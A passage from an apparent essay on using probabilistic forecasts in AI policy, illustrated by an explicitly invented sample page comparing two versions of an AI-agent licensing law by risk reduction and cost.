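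Scenarios are probably more useful than forecasts for assessing a worldwide pause, because a forecast of its effects would depend heavily on the predictor's starting assumptions. Other licensing schemes provide some evidence about the effects of an agent licence, so rough probabilities would help legislators decide how much to spend.

### A sample page for a legislator

All the numbers on this page are invented.

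**Two versions of an agent licence, for the committee vote on 14 March 2028**

How likely is it that an AI agent will cause more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident, anywhere in the world, by 31 December 2032?

| | No new law | Version A: agents sold to customers | Version B: also agents used inside AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 20% (10–35%) | 17% (9–31%) | 13% (6–26%) |
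| Reduction in risk | – | 3 points (0.5 to 6) | 7 points (−1 to 15) |
| Chance that the law raises the risk | – | 6% | 13% |
| Cost by the end of 2032 | – | $9 billion ($5–16 billion) | $28 billion ($15–60 billion) |
| Cost per point of risk removed | – | $3 billion | $4 billion |

The ranges leave out the lowest and highest 10% of the predictor's estimates. Choosing B instead of A removes another 4 points of risk for another $19 billion, or about $4.8 billion per point.

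Both forecasts assume that the law starts on 1 January 2029 and that Congress pays for 300 inspectors. With only 50 inspectors, the reduction would be 1 point for A and 2 points for B. The biggest uncertainty is whether AI companies would respond to B by moving their own research abroad. If more than a third of it moved, B would raise the risk. The predictor drew on 14 licensing schemes for other products, but none for AI agents.

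By June 2029, about 70% of the companies that sell such agents should have applied for a licence. If fewer than 40% have applied, the expected reduction under either version halves. If American AI companies are adding computing power abroad twice as fast as at home, research is probably moving abroad, and the committee should ask for a new forecast of B's effects.

The committee's majority chose both versions. Nobody asked about a compute cap, a licence limited to hospitals and power grids, the benefits people would lose if useful agents arrived later, or incidents after 2032.
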